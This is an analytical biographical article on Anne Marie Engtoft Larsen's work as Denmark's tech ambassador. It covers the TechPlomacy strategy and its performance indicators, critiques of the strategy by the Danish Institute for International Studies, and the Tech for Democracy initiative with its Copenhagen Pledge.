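# Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen as Denmark's Tech Ambassador

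## The post and the person appointed to it in 2020

Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen, a Danish political economist, was Denmark's second tech ambassador. She took up the post in the autumn of 2020 and had left it by September 2026. A tech ambassador is a diplomat who represents the Danish government to technology companies and in international talks on technology. Denmark was the first country to create such a post, in 2017. The post belongs to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and is part of a wider policy of tech diplomacy, under which Denmark treats technology as a foreign and security policy matter and deals with large tech companies through diplomats. The ministry brands this policy "TechPlomacy".

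### Why Denmark created the post

Anders Samuelsen, then foreign minister, announced the plan in January 2017 and justified it mostly by the size of technology companies. He said companies like Google, Apple and Microsoft "affect Denmark just as much as entire countries", a remark that The Local's *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role* (2017) repeated when he filled the post that May. In the full article, which the USC Center on Public Diplomacy republished, Samuelsen gave the ambassador the tasks of finding out where technology was heading and promoting Danish interests and values. Those interests were partly commercial, as the ambassador would also help to attract investors and promote Danish innovation abroad, according to Øresund Startups' *Denmark appoints new tech ambassador*.

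The ministry's Office of the Danish Tech Ambassador later gave a fuller account in *The TechPlomacy Approach*, which names three trends. Technology was changing society across borders through, for example, automation, the use of social media in elections, and digital businesses that are hard to tax. Technology companies had gained economic and political power equal to or greater than that of states, while policy-makers found it increasingly hard to keep up. States had also begun to compete over technologies such as artificial intelligence and 5G networks. A government that dealt only with other governments would therefore miss information it needed and have no direct way to influence some of the most important actors.

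Some of this is probably hindsight. The page dates from Jeppe Kofod's time as foreign minister, which began in 2019. It focuses heavily on rivalry between states, which Samuelsen barely mentioned in his reported remarks of 2017.

### What a tech ambassador can and cannot do

The tech ambassador's office uses ordinary diplomatic methods with technology companies. When a Danish authority has a concern or a question, for example about disinformation, terrorist material online or digital taxation, the office asks the company for a meeting and presents the government's position. It then reports what it has learned, by diplomatic cable among other means, so that officials in Denmark can prepare. The office also tries to influence international talks on technology by seeking allies among other governments, working through multilateral bodies, and joining multi-stakeholder partnerships, which involve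 companies, civil society and technical experts as well as governments.

A tech ambassador cannot make or enforce law. Parliament and the European Union legislate, and regulators and courts impose fines. A company also lacks a state's reasons for receiving an ambassador, because it has no embassy in Copenhagen to protect and can decline a meeting without breaching any diplomatic obligation. The ambassador's limited leverage is that a company may want early notice of where Danish or EU policy is going, or may suspect that a complaint it ignores will lead to regulation. Martin Rune Hoxer, who ran Denmark's innovation centre in Shanghai, acknowledged that the role depends on companies' willingness to talk. He told FST Government, an Australian publication on technology in the public sector, in 2021, "This role will only work if our ambassador has dialogue partners."

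This also makes results hard to trace, because a company that changes course after meeting a Danish diplomat has usually heard from regulators, customers and much larger governments too.

### From Klynge to Engtoft Larsen

The first tech ambassador was Casper Klynge, a career diplomat who was ambassador to Indonesia when Samuelsen chose him. He had worked in the Balkans, Sudan and Afghanistan for the Danish government, NATO and the EU. On 17 January 2020, Microsoft announced that Klynge would become its vice president for European government affairs from 1 March. Microsoft was one of three companies Samuelsen had cited when explaining why Denmark needed a tech ambassador. In *New crew, (almost) same mission*, Klynge presented the move as continuity, saying he had helped governments understand the industry and would now help Microsoft understand Europe.

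Denmark took about six months to name a successor, announcing Engtoft Larsen's appointment in August 2020. Ruengchinda (2020), in *The Danish Embassy in China is looking forward...*, reported that the embassy in Beijing introduced her on 25 August. She was 33 and came from the World Economic Forum, the Swiss-based organisation that runs the annual meeting in Davos. According to The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark to get new tech ambassador*, she was the youngest Dane ever to become an ambassador.

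Kofod's reported comments were more about the initiative than about Engtoft Larsen. He wanted Denmark to shape the digital future according to its own values "and not the other way around". He said this required a new strategy and a relaunch, a "tech version 2.0", with a more goal-directed effort to get the tech giants to behave as good global citizens. The Copenhagen Post reported these remarks alongside Klynge's admission that he had found it hard to have meaningful discussions with the companies. Together, they suggest that Kofod thought the first three years had lacked clear aims, though he did not put it so bluntly.

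Engtoft Larsen has dated her appointment only to 2020. The best available date for when she began work is October 2020, which rests on the word of one colleague, Hoxer. In his interview the following year, he placed her appointment "last October", but the announcement was already public in August, so he most likely meant the month she started.

### The office and where it sat

The mandate was global, and the ministry at first described the office as having a presence in three places. Engtoft Larsen worked from Silicon Valley, with a second office at the ministry in Copenhagen and representatives in the Danish embassy in Beijing. Hoxer told FST Government that the job in China, as in the United States and Europe, was to start a dialogue with big tech companies and governments. He also hoped the ambassador's title would open doors for Danish researchers and firms, so the commercial side of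 the 2017 plan remained.

The arrangement changed in 2023. The Office of the Danish Tech Ambassador announced that Engtoft Larsen would move to Copenhagen on 1 August and leave a team in California. Its notice, *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement*, is undated but evidently from that year. Lars Løkke Rasmussen, by then foreign minister, cited growing technological rivalry and the weight of technology issues in the EU. Engtoft Larsen added that the dialogue with the American companies had matured enough for her staff in Silicon Valley to handle the daily work.

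The ministry probably removed Beijing from its description in 2023 or later, judging by the ambassador's change of surname during her tenure, when she became Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still listed her as Engtoft Larsen for its digital ministerial meeting in December 2022, while the ministry's press list, *TechPlomacy in the news*, has her as Engtoft Meldgaard at an event on 7 September 2023. An old version of the office's *Team* page uses the new surname and still includes Beijing, but the biography on the ministry's newer site, *Meet the Ambassador*, lists only Silicon Valley and Copenhagen. This change in the website's wording does not establish when, or whether, the representatives in the embassy stopped doing the work.

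### What she argued at the World Economic Forum

Engtoft Larsen worked at the Forum in Geneva from 2017 to 2020. According to the ministry's biography, *Meet the Ambassador*, she led its work on the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" and global public goods. The Forum uses the first phrase for the combined effect of artificial intelligence, robotics, biotechnology, connected devices and similar technologies. Global public goods are things like a stable climate, which benefit everyone whether or not they pay, so markets tend to undersupply them. Her job was to bring companies, governments and civil society together to work on the obstacles that keep new technology from helping with such problems. She co-wrote everything discussed below, so she put her name to the arguments, but it is not possible to say which of them began with her.

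The most theoretical of these works is *Values, Ethics and Innovation*, a white paper from August 2018. In it, Philbeck, Davis and Engtoft Larsen (2018) argue that technologies carry the values and interests of the people who make them, and then narrow or widen the choices open to everyone else. They reject two views that they think most business leaders and senior policy-makers hold. One is that technologies are mere tools, and more of them means more opportunity. The other is that technology drives history and people can only adapt.

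Their main example is the car. Around 1900, steam, electric and petrol vehicles all looked like plausible replacements for the horse. Petrol won because of investment, business models and politics as well as engineering. Once the system had formed around it, engineers had much more reason to improve petrol engines than to work on the alternatives. Suburban sprawl, oil dependence and pollution followed. They say none of this was inevitable, because governments chose the tax incentives and how much to spend on roads and public transport.

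The three were fairly gloomy, for a Forum publication, about who gains from technology. They wrote that technologies already in wide use were "slowly fracturing social cohesion" and widening inequality, and that nobody could any longer assume that economic progress brought social progress. They also explained how a well-meant project can overlook the concerns of the people it affects. A city might assume that every resident would welcome a network of air-quality sensors, while homeowners in a poor district might reasonably fear that the readings would lower the value of their houses.

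They also don't expect consumers to fix the problem by buying better products, which people cannot realistically do when those products cost too much or are too inconvenient to get. Engtoft Larsen had sat on the board of the Danish Consumer Council, where people would be familiar with the point that shoppers' choices have little influence on how companies design products.

The case for acting early rests on the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology's effects are hard to foresee, but by the time they are clear, the technology is too embedded in the economy to change easily. Philbeck and colleagues see the American approach as putting innovation first and regulating late, and the European approach as precautionary, with more attention to how technology is developed. They lean towards the European approach and take as their model the EU's data protection regulation, which requires organisations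 to consider privacy from the first stage of design. They want institutions that promote responsible innovation, set fair rules for competition, protect vulnerable communities and manage systemic risks before they materialise.

But the white paper shows limited enthusiasm for coercion. It criticises traditional institutions for motivating by "enforcing penalties", favours newer ones that would work through influence, and is hopeful about alternatives to cumbersome regulation. It treats industry's requests for guidance as a good sign, and quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, telling the US Senate in April 2018 that the question was which regulation was right. A sceptic would reply that a company under investigation has good reason to welcome regulation in general while opposing particular rules. The white paper has no real answer to that objection, and a diplomat whose only instrument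 is influence faces the same difficulty.

Two texts from January 2020 are more concrete. The World Economic Forum produced *Unlocking Technology for the Global Goals* (2020) with the consultancy PwC. It has seven lead authors, five from PwC and two from the Forum, including Engtoft Larsen. They collected more than 300 applications of new technology and compared them with the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, which contain 169 targets. They concluded that existing applications could help with 70% of the targets. This figure counts the targets for which they judged that a useful application existed. It does not measure how much any application would achieve or how likely anyone was to pay for it.

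The paper found that companies had adopted new technology mainly where it was profitable, in fields such as energy, industry and healthcare, and much less where the benefits would go to society at large. Some workable ideas never got past the demonstration stage because they lacked a short-term business case. Broadband access was also very unequal, at less than 1% in countries with a low level of human development and 28.3% in those with a high level. The paper warned that the largely "hands-off approach" to technology up to then risked "potentially catastrophic consequences for society".

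Engtoft Larsen made the same case to a wider audience in an article with two of her co-authors, *2030: from technology optimism to technology realism* (Herweijer, Gawel and Engtoft Larsen, 2020). They called for a shift away from the race for short-term growth and commercial gain, and wrote that useful applications were often missing in the places and among the people that needed them most.

Their remedy gives governments a good deal to do:

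- write codes and standards for responsible technology, and rules for the use of data;
- use public purchasing to demand responsible conduct from suppliers;
- pay for infrastructure such as broadband, and for research where the public benefit is large and the private return small;
- support early-stage ventures, including through guarantees on price;
- reform labour markets, social safety nets and education.

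The article's list differs slightly from the report's. It adds tax reform and specifies that governments should write the codes in consultation with industry. Neither list includes competition law, which is odd because fair rules for competition had been one of the four duties in the 2018 white paper, and Denmark had a tech ambassador because of the power of a few very large companies.

Her earlier career fits this mixture of aims and methods. According to the World Economic Forum's *Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen*, she had spent two years as a political and communication adviser to the Red-Green Alliance, a socialist party in the Danish parliament, and had co-founded Democratic Capital, a network that pressed customer-owned pension funds, insurers and energy companies to invest responsibly. Concern about who gains from growth would fit either organisation, but the method she favoured at the Forum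 is much closer to Democratic Capital's approach of getting institutions that already hold the money to use it differently.

Most of what Engtoft Larsen asked of governments in January 2020 was outside the powers of the job she accepted that summer, since a tech ambassador has no research budget and no say over tax or public purchasing. The coalition-building did carry over, as did the attempt to persuade companies to take on responsibilities that no law yet imposed on them.

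## The 2021 strategy and direct talks with tech companies

In February 2021, about four months after Engtoft Larsen started work, Kofod launched the new strategy he had promised. It ran to the end of 2023. Engtoft Larsen (2021), in *Fælles om den digitale fremtid*, a Danish article whose title means roughly "Together on the digital future", gave its three priorities:

- The tech giants must live up to their social responsibility and operate on fair terms.
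- Global digital rules must start from democratic values and human rights.
- Technology must support Denmark's security and safety.

Denmark's main demand was that companies promote responsible technology in proportion to their size and impact, according to Digital Watch's *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy Strategy* (2021). The ministry also wanted citizens and parliaments to have more say over technology. The central principle of its launch text, which appears in Ruengchinda's *Denmark launches new strategy for 'TechPlomacy'*, was that the rights and laws people live by offline should also apply online, though a company could agree with this and the other aims without changing its practices.

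The security priority was mostly about rivalry between states. The ministry wrote that technology was central to the contest between the United States and China, and that investment in research was shifting the balance of power. Liebetrau (2021) quoted these passages in *Danmark må vågne op og tage stilling til techudfordrerne* and saw a risk that Denmark's armed forces would fall out of step with close allies if they did not keep up with new military technology. Engtoft Larsen wrote little about this in her article. She gave most weight to democracy and human rights online, which she placed at the core of a struggle over values to protect democratic debate. She wrote that, like the climate, they need work in most areas of business and policy.

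The ministry also planned a tech council to advise on the work. The ministry later reported on 21 targets, but none of them concerned the council, so the results don't show what happened to it.

### How much of this was new

Engtoft Larsen did not simply turn a commercial post into a political one, though the original post did have a business side. An official at Denmark's business ministry told NPR (2017) that his foreign ministry colleagues were "heavily engaged in the business agenda", although Samuelsen denied that the ambassador would be a sales gimmick.

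Klynge was already sharply critical of the companies the year before Engtoft Larsen was appointed. He told Rubin and Bojesen (2019), in *Dansk diplomati efter den teknologiske revolution*, that there was often a need to bang the table and demand more responsibility. He had waited nine months to meet an executive at one of the largest companies in Silicon Valley, although his government had high-priority matters to raise, and he called this a real democratic problem. He also cited Kofod's view that Denmark had been too naive about what technology was doing to society, so the critical line was government policy before Engtoft Larsen arrived.

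The commercial work also continued under Engtoft Larsen. *Responsibility*, which lists the office's aims under the first priority, includes a target of contributing to 10 export opportunities and foreign investments. In *KPI 4*, which reports on that target, the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador called diplomatic and commercial interests "two sides of the same coin". Its best example is Atom Computing, an American quantum computing company that opened its European offices in Copenhagen after meeting the Danish digital minister. The office does not say how much the meeting influenced the company's decision.

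*Denmark's 'techplomacy' efforts should confront inequalities*, a policy brief written after the launch by the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), gave another explanation for the change in tone. It found the new strategy more critical than the earlier approach and more sceptical about innovation. It attributed this to wider public anger at Silicon Valley, which had grown after the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data and after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The scandal fits the Danish timeline well, since Klynge also said it had changed the debate. The attack came only weeks before the launch, probably too late to affect much of the strategy's text.

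The policy's openness does look new. Engtoft Larsen wrote that diplomats rarely make their aims public in this way, and that Denmark did so to win support from companies, citizens and other governments. In *Updating diplomacy* (Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, apparently from the second half of 2021), she pointed to 21 public key performance indicators by which anyone could judge the work. She also gave civil society a larger role. She argued that tech diplomats should include activists and journalists in their talks with companies, because they are often the first to notice the harm a technology does. This resembles her earlier work at the World Economic Forum. She probably inherited a critical policy and made it more open and more concerned with democracy, though how much of the strategy she wrote is unknown.

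### How the talks worked

*Fieldnotes from the Bay* (Eggeling, 2024) described a Palo Alto office of five diplomats and two interns. Engtoft Larsen wrote that the team took specific cases to the companies' headquarters and arranged high-level meetings between the industry and like-minded countries.

She drew some practical lessons from this in *Updating diplomacy*. Reaching the right level of a company takes time but is worthwhile when a government has a specific problem to solve. Diplomats also need to have something to offer, and she thought companies were interested in understanding governments' concerns. Companies differ from one another as much as countries do in their business models, culture and maturity, so an approach that works with one may fail with another. She also observed that what the team learned made other Danish ministries more aware of the security side of technology and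 informed their policies.

She argued that Denmark has a bigger platform than its size suggests. It is one of the most digitalised countries in the world, with advanced public digital services, companies that show what responsible technology looks like, a network of embassies and a strong civil society. She could also cite public opinion: in a 2020 survey for the ministry, only 3% of Danes thought companies should set the guidelines for new technology. These strengths give companies reasons to listen to Denmark but don't enable it to make them act, which is presumably why she also wanted the EU to have a strong voice. Jovan Kurbalija, who heads the diplomacy training organisation DiploFoundation, was blunter in a 2024 news story carried by Nordot, saying that Denmark could not negotiate AI rules with tech companies because that was the EU's job.

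Both sides said the talks were going well. *Articles*, from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, lists a December 2020 IT Watch interview with a headline in which Engtoft Larsen says she thinks Silicon Valley has understood the message. In a Politiken headline from August 2021, the tech giants say that when Denmark speaks, they listen, "all the way to the top". Both sides had an obvious reason to say so. It would be a real improvement if executives had become easier to reach since Klynge's nine-month wait, but the ministry published no waiting times, list of meetings or similar records that would show it.

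### Three cases with named companies

Only one of the 21 KPIs required companies to behave differently. Under it, the ministry aimed to achieve "concrete changes in conduct" in at least five cases that it had raised for Danish authorities. *KPI 3*, by the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, names three.

When a Danish football star had a heart attack, TikTok's recommendation algorithm spread the footage. The player was almost certainly Christian Eriksen, who collapsed during a European Championship match in June 2021. The office put Danish stakeholders in immediate contact with TikTok so that they could ask the company to limit the spread. It writes that the footage was "until then" part of the recommendation algorithm, which implies that TikTok stopped recommending it. The office does not give TikTok's account, and the company might have acted anyway, given how many people around the world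 had watched the match.

The office worked with Google to get Greenlandic and Faroese, the languages of the two self-governing territories in the Kingdom of Denmark, accepted as standard languages in the Play Store. The change was meant to help local developers. In an interview with Courtney Radsch for Tech Policy Press, Engtoft Larsen also discussed how to accommodate non-English and indigenous languages in an industry focused on scale (Hendrix, 2023, *A Conversation with Denmark's Tech Ambassador*).

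The third case was about speed. The office helped to hurry along Apple's approval of Coronapas, the Danish government's app for the pandemic.

Google made a lasting change to a product. TikTok made a one-off decision about some footage, and Apple made a decision sooner than it otherwise would have, which is hard to call a "change in conduct". None of the three cases cost a company much money or changed its business model. They fit Engtoft Larsen's own lesson that access is most useful for solving a specific problem, but they fall far short of getting tech giants to accept responsibility in proportion to their power.

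The government did make one request closer to that aim. As part of a 2022 media policy agreement, it formally asked the leading platforms in Denmark for more transparency and better access for researchers. The office lists the request as an achievement in *KPI 1* but reports no answer from any platform.

### What the ministry counted as results

Most of the other KPIs measured things the ministry could deliver alone or with friendly governments, such as reports, proposals, visits and meetings. It did well on several of them. The office sent home about 20 diplomatic cables and analyses a year, twice the target, according to *KPI 6*. In *KPI 8*, it counted media coverage and conference appearances as results in themselves.

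The office's work on Danish policy is harder to assess because it always contributed alongside others. It helped with a government white paper that set out nine principles for a stronger social contract between democracies and big tech companies, covering democratic oversight, children's safety and support for public debate. It also helped create a taskforce to coordinate technology policy across ministries. Abroad, the office says in *KPI 2* that it contributed insights to the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's main laws on online platforms and on the market power of the largest ones, but it doesn't identify any provision that Denmark changed.

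The ministry's largest claim is that Denmark led the work to establish a digital diplomacy for the EU. In *KPI 9*, the office reports that all 27 member states supported the Danish vision and that this "led directly" to an EU office in Silicon Valley. The ministry gave a similar account to the Danish parliament, which published it. Engtoft Larsen made the same claim in Politiken in September 2022, under a headline crediting Denmark with laying the groundwork for the EU mission. The EU office does exist, but it is a change in how the EU conducts diplomacy rather than in how companies behave. Klynge had said in 2019 that Denmark and France had just launched a joint vision for Europe in the digital age, and that the next step was to bring the EU's foreign ministers together. The credit is therefore less certain, because the work started before Engtoft Larsen took up the post and France had a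 part in it.

The ministry told parliament that NATO had increased its focus on new technology at Denmark's initiative. It said this had led to strategic discussions in the alliance and paved the way for a quantum accelerator in Denmark under DIANA, NATO's innovation programme. The ambassador's own part in this is less clear. Her office was supposed to build "a structured collaboration" between the industry, NATO and the EU. For this, *KPI 16* lists a visit by NATO's assistant secretary general David van Weel, a briefing to a NATO innovation board and several meetings. A separate target called for a high-level NATO visit to Silicon Valley. *KPI 17* reports this target as met by a visit by van Weel in March 2024, a few months after the strategy period had ended.

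The Cyber and Tech Retreat is a yearly meeting in the San Francisco area that Denmark runs with Australia. Diplomats from like-minded countries discuss cyber security and technology policy, and talk directly with company executives about issues including gaps in regulation. Klynge and his Australian colleague held the first retreat in April 2019, when they took more than 20 ambassadors by bus to meetings at companies including Microsoft, Facebook, Apple and Google. Klynge said the aim was for many countries to give the industry the same message at once, which is a sensible way for small countries to get more attention. The office's *KPI 10* reports that Denmark turned these contacts into a formal network of cyber and tech ambassadors in 2022, and the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs now says more than 30 countries attend the retreat.

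That growth is a real achievement in bringing countries together. But one of the security KPIs was to hold talks between the industry and at least 20 like-minded countries, and the first retreat had already exceeded that number two years before the strategy began.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Denmark and International Media Support, a Danish organisation that helps journalists abroad, held closed-door meetings on Russian disinformation. According to *KPI 19*, the meetings brought Ukrainian officials and civil society together with key tech companies. The office doesn't name the companies or report what they agreed to do.

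On child safety, it hosted three Danish ministers on visits to platforms. It also says in *KPI 20* that it helped solve several cases where social media content threatened the wellbeing of Danish children. These cases may be the missing examples of changed conduct, but it gives no company, date or description that would confirm this.

The weakest results are on democracy. The ministry had wanted a dialogue with 10 European tech companies that would lead to a European tech alliance. In *KPI 11*, the office says only that it "initiated dialogue" with leading companies, without naming them, giving a number or mentioning an alliance. Another target was a partnership with companies, NGOs and other countries to monitor digitally driven violence, including potential genocide. In *KPI 12*, one of its franker reports, the office points to other partnerships under Tech for Democracy, the Danish-led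 initiative it began in 2021, but admits that none focused on genocide and that "we have not yet had the impact that was envisioned".

### The criticism from DIIS

Denmark's original policy was to treat the Silicon Valley giants as quasi-states, but DIIS thought the basic problem was that the companies did not want diplomatic relations. The lack of access to their leaders then undermined the whole effort. DIIS also thought Denmark's aims had been far too broad, covering areas where its foreign service had no influence. Cyber regulation and deterrence, for example, mattered to Denmark, but it probably could not affect them.

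It recommended focusing on a single priority, inequality. Its examples included facial recognition that fails more often for people of colour, software that marks down women's job applications, and automated welfare systems that punish poor parents. It argued that companies were unlikely to fix these problems themselves. In its account, Google fired its AI ethics lead, Timnit Gebru, in December 2020 after she objected to the censorship of a research paper on how large language models could worsen inequality and bias.

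DIIS wanted the ambassador to rely less on changing the minds of Silicon Valley leaders and more on the ministry's existing expertise on inequality, which came from its development work, and its partnerships with UN organisations that collect large amounts of data on vulnerable people. Denmark could also support EU reform of digital taxation and pay for research and investigative journalism to document harms, which would give negotiators better evidence. The institute also wanted less attention to Danish commercial interests.

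The case for narrowing the aims is strong, and the failed plan to monitor genocide illustrates DIIS's concern. But inequality is an odd choice as the narrow aim. DIIS itself called it "a monumental challenge" and proposed breaking it into parts such as bias, exclusion, privacy and transparency, which together cover much of technology policy. An office that raises cases for every Danish authority would also struggle to turn down those unrelated to inequality. Funding journalists and researchers is the more practical suggestion, because it needs no company's consent.

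The ministry did not take DIIS's main advice. None of the 21 KPIs mentions inequality, although the ministry had already set them in the strategy that DIIS was responding to. The closest is *KPI 14*, a target to help civil society in developing countries withstand digital threats such as surveillance and internet shutdowns. Security remained one of the three priorities, and the office kept promoting Danish business.

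The later record partly counters DIIS's criticism about access. The TikTok and Apple cases suggest that Danish diplomats could get a company's attention quickly on urgent matters, and executives met them at the retreats, but this is still well short of regular talks with the people who run the companies. The Google case also complicates the criticism. DIIS wanted Denmark to work on problems such as exclusion and advised the office to move beyond direct talks with Silicon Valley. The office used those talks to get a platform to recognise Greenlandic and Faroese, which is a small remedy for exclusion.

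## Tech for Democracy and the Copenhagen Pledge

With Tech for Democracy, the ministry tried to get governments, companies and civil society to work together on shared problems, whereas its direct talks dealt with one company and one problem at a time. The initiative was part of the ministry's work on the 2021 strategy's democracy priority. Its two main components were the Copenhagen Pledge, a voluntary political commitment, and the action coalitions, working groups that each took on one problem.

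### From the 2021 conference to the second summit

Kofod started the initiative as foreign minister. It opened with events called the Days of Action from 8 to 12 November 2021 and a virtual conference on 18 November, according to APC, an international network of digital rights groups. At the conference, the ministry launched the pledge and a "Year of Action", during which participants would turn their ideas into practical results.

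Denmark also wanted something to bring to the Summit for Democracy, which US President Joe Biden hosted in December 2021 and again in 2023. In *Tale til Summit for Democracy den 10. december 2021*, Prime Minister Frederiksen (2021) presented Tech for Democracy and said Denmark wanted new public-private partnerships to deliver "some concrete solutions" in the coming year. The solutions would support civil society and human rights defenders online, help children and young people, and make reliable information easier to find. She also wanted to work with the United States against gender-based abuse online.

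The ministry and its partners set up ten action coalitions for the Year of Action. More than 20 Danish civil society organisations formed a working group, and 90 experts from 40 countries joined two advisory groups. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) ran pilot projects in Peru, Tunisia, Pakistan and Kenya.

The pledge's main publicity push came ten months after its launch. WACC, an international organisation that promotes communication rights, described it as "unveiled" on 5 September 2022, when it had more than 110 signatories. On 22 September, the ministry, Microsoft and the digital rights group Access Now held an event alongside the UN General Assembly. The programme in Global Goals Week's *Tech for Democracy* listed Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as the opening speaker and Kofod as the keynote speaker.

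The second summit, in March 2023, ended in Washington with a session on technology. Han and Delaney reported in *At Summit for Democracy, US targets tech tools used by repressive governments* that the session covered the misuse of commercial spyware and the shaping of emerging technologies. Engtoft Larsen travelled to Washington for the summit.

### What Engtoft Larsen did

Engtoft Larsen's most visible job in Tech for Democracy was to promote it abroad. The programme for the Atlantic Council's *360/Open Summit* listed her as presenting the initiative in June 2021, five months before the conference, in a session on the joint responsibility of states, multilateral organisations and companies. In 2023, ITU's *Technology for Democracy* listed her as the opening speaker at a UN forum session on what UNDP had learned from the initiative. She did not run the initiative day to day. The Danish Ministry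 of Foreign Affairs' *The Tech for Democracy initiative* lists a project group in the ministry as the contact, and Frederiksen and Kofod spoke at the most prominent events.

She explained her reasoning most fully in an interview for the Bertelsmann Foundation's *Democracy Needs Tech Support*, published in December 2022. She said democracy was shrinking while digital technology had become part of everything people did. Legislation could not yet solve the whole problem, she argued, so the people who made, used and governed technology also needed to share democratic values. She made a similar argument in the April 2023 interview published by Hendrix, saying Europe had been "a little too slow" to regulate and diplomats had to engage with companies until better rules arrived. She therefore saw voluntary commitments as a supplement to regulation rather than a substitute for it.

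Some of what she told the Bertelsmann Foundation doesn't fit the other evidence. She praised the pledge's strong language on election integrity, but the text mentions elections only once, in a general statement of concern. She counted UN agencies among the signatories, although no signatory identified itself as a multilateral organisation in the survey that came with the pledge. UN bodies did take part in the coalitions, so she may have confused coalition members with signatories. She also spoke of partners working on twelve issues, but there were ten coalitions.

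She gave two examples of practical work. Before Kenya's general election in August 2022, the initiative consulted parliamentarians, candidates and technology companies about misogyny in the campaign. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the closed-door meetings on disinformation gave Ukrainian civil society direct contacts at the largest platforms. She said these contacts could get content removed quickly through company headquarters in California, when ordinary reporting channels might have achieved nothing.

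The Ukrainian example is the closest the initiative came to a documented change in what companies did. *Tech for Democracy*, a review of the Year of Action by Fejerskov, Pejstrup and Tjalve, partly supports her account. It reports "concrete measures" to monitor platforms and amplify credible voices. But some of the larger steps, such as special operations centres for moderating content in high-risk areas, were only suggestions to companies. Neither account gives the amount of content the companies removed.

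### What signatories promised

The pledge shares the 2021 strategy's central principle that offline rights also apply online. According to the text in WACC's *The Copenhagen Pledge* (2022), signatories promise to support democratic institutions and open debate and to make civil society more resilient, through six kinds of work:

1. apply democratic values and a human rights-based approach when designing and using technology;
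2. share good practice and work together on solutions for democracy online;
3. develop digital public goods that help people take part in democratic processes;
4. support technology that helps civil society protect people from human rights abuses;
5. improve the digital skills and safety of civil society;
6. use technology to narrow digital divides, especially for marginalised groups.

Organisations signed the pledge by filling in a survey. They stated their type and nationality, ticked as many of the six commitments as they wished, and described how they planned to meet them. The two most general commitments were the most popular, with 78% choosing the first and 80% the second. The third and sixth were the least popular, at 58% each. Only three of about 200 signatories explicitly promised funding as a key part of their plans.

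The pledge has no deadlines, reporting requirements or penalties, and nothing in it is legally binding.

Fejerskov and colleagues counted 202 signatories, but their breakdown by type adds up to 209: 98 civil society organisations, 65 companies and other private organisations, 33 national governments and 13 academic institutions. Their chart puts civil society at 45%, which is about 91 of 202. Replacing 98 with 91 makes the total 202, so the 98 is most likely a mistake. The 33 government signatories may also represent fewer than 33 countries, since the review elsewhere calls them government agencies.

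### Why Microsoft and GitHub signed

Both companies announced in September 2022 that they had signed the pledge. In *Joining the Copenhagen Pledge*, Microsoft cited the war in Ukraine, where cyberattacks and influence operations accompanied the fighting, as its main reason. It said the industry had a responsibility to design technology with human rights in mind, but that governments also needed stronger international systems and new forms of diplomacy.

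Microsoft joined two coalitions, one on information integrity in elections and one on civil society's access to UN meetings. As part of the elections coalition, it was launching a global media literacy campaign and working with the International Foundation for Electoral Systems to strengthen investigative journalism about elections. It also said it would report any influence operations its analysts found targeting elections. Some of this built on its existing Democracy Forward programme, so it is hard to say how much the pledge added.

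GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting platform, promised less. *Why we signed the Copenhagen Pledge on Tech for Democracy* linked the pledge to things GitHub already did, including its content moderation policies and its work to keep the platform available to developers in places such as Iran. GitHub said it had more to do but named no new project. It acknowledged its commercial interest, saying that developers have more opportunities when people trust technology. It also urged other signatories to be careful about actions that might make the internet less open.

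### The DIIS review of the Year of Action

The ministry commissioned the review from DIIS, which had also written the earlier brief criticising Danish tech diplomacy. Fejerskov and colleagues used the 202 survey answers, internal and public documents, and more than thirty interviews with officials, civil society organisations and companies. They say the review is not a formal evaluation of the initiative's effects. They made the answers anonymous, so readers cannot compare a particular company's promises with its later actions. Many of the interviewees had taken part in the initiative and had some reason to want it to continue, so their criticism is more informative than their praise.

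The most favourable finding is that many partnerships would probably not have been as deep without Tech for Democracy. Some of the coalitions produced substantial work. One surveyed more than 7,000 civil society organisations in over 100 countries about what they needed from digital technology. Another, led by the aid organisation DanChurchAid, published a report on online harassment and censorship of women human rights defenders. A third, whose partners included the United States, Britain and Australia, compiled good practice on online gender-based harassment. Most of this was research and guidance, and the review does not show how much of it governments or companies adopted.

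Some companies took a deep interest, but many coalitions struggled to get a conversation with the industry at all, and few companies set aside resources. The reviewers noted that ethics and human rights teams were among the first that technology companies were laying off at the time. They also saw a problem with the whole approach, because the more comfortable companies are with proposed changes, the less radical those changes are likely to be.

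Engtoft Larsen's office was thought to have helped Denmark bring people together in a way other agencies could not. But its involvement also exposed the initiative to criticism for being too close to the technology sector.

The timetable was another problem. One interviewee said, "We needed a year of preparation before a year of action." The reviewers found that the initiative lacked clear objectives and that its political support fluctuated. Many signatories came from the Global South, but the reviewers thought the coalitions too often used organisations there to carry out local projects and gave them less central roles.

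### One coalition in detail: responsible technology

The Danish Institute for Human Rights, an independent state-funded institution, coordinated the coalition on responsible technology from November 2021 to December 2023. The institute's *Action coalition on responsible technology* lists the coalition's partners as the UN human rights office's B-Tech project, the Global Network Initiative (GNI), the consultancy BSR, and two Nordic telecoms companies, Ericsson and Telia. None of the big American platforms is listed as a partner in its own name.

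The coalition worked on human rights due diligence, in which a company looks for ways its business may harm people's rights and tries to prevent or reduce that harm. Members were supposed to identify gaps in the existing guidance and help fill them. One of its three workstreams looked at whether new laws on technology were consistent with each other. It held four roundtables between June 2022 and February 2023, with about 100 attendees in all, and a panel at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Addis Ababa.

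The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Action Coalition on Responsible Technology / Workstream 3* summarises some practical problems raised in the discussions. Technology companies may find the language of human rights harder to use than that of algorithmic impact assessments, even though the methods overlap a lot. Very prescriptive reporting rules could lead companies to tick boxes without dealing with the harm. The summary nevertheless recommends that regulators make consultation with affected people a compulsory part of due diligence. This was useful policy work, but it fits poorly with the claim by the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador that the coalitions were "not policy forums" and existed to deliver concrete solutions.

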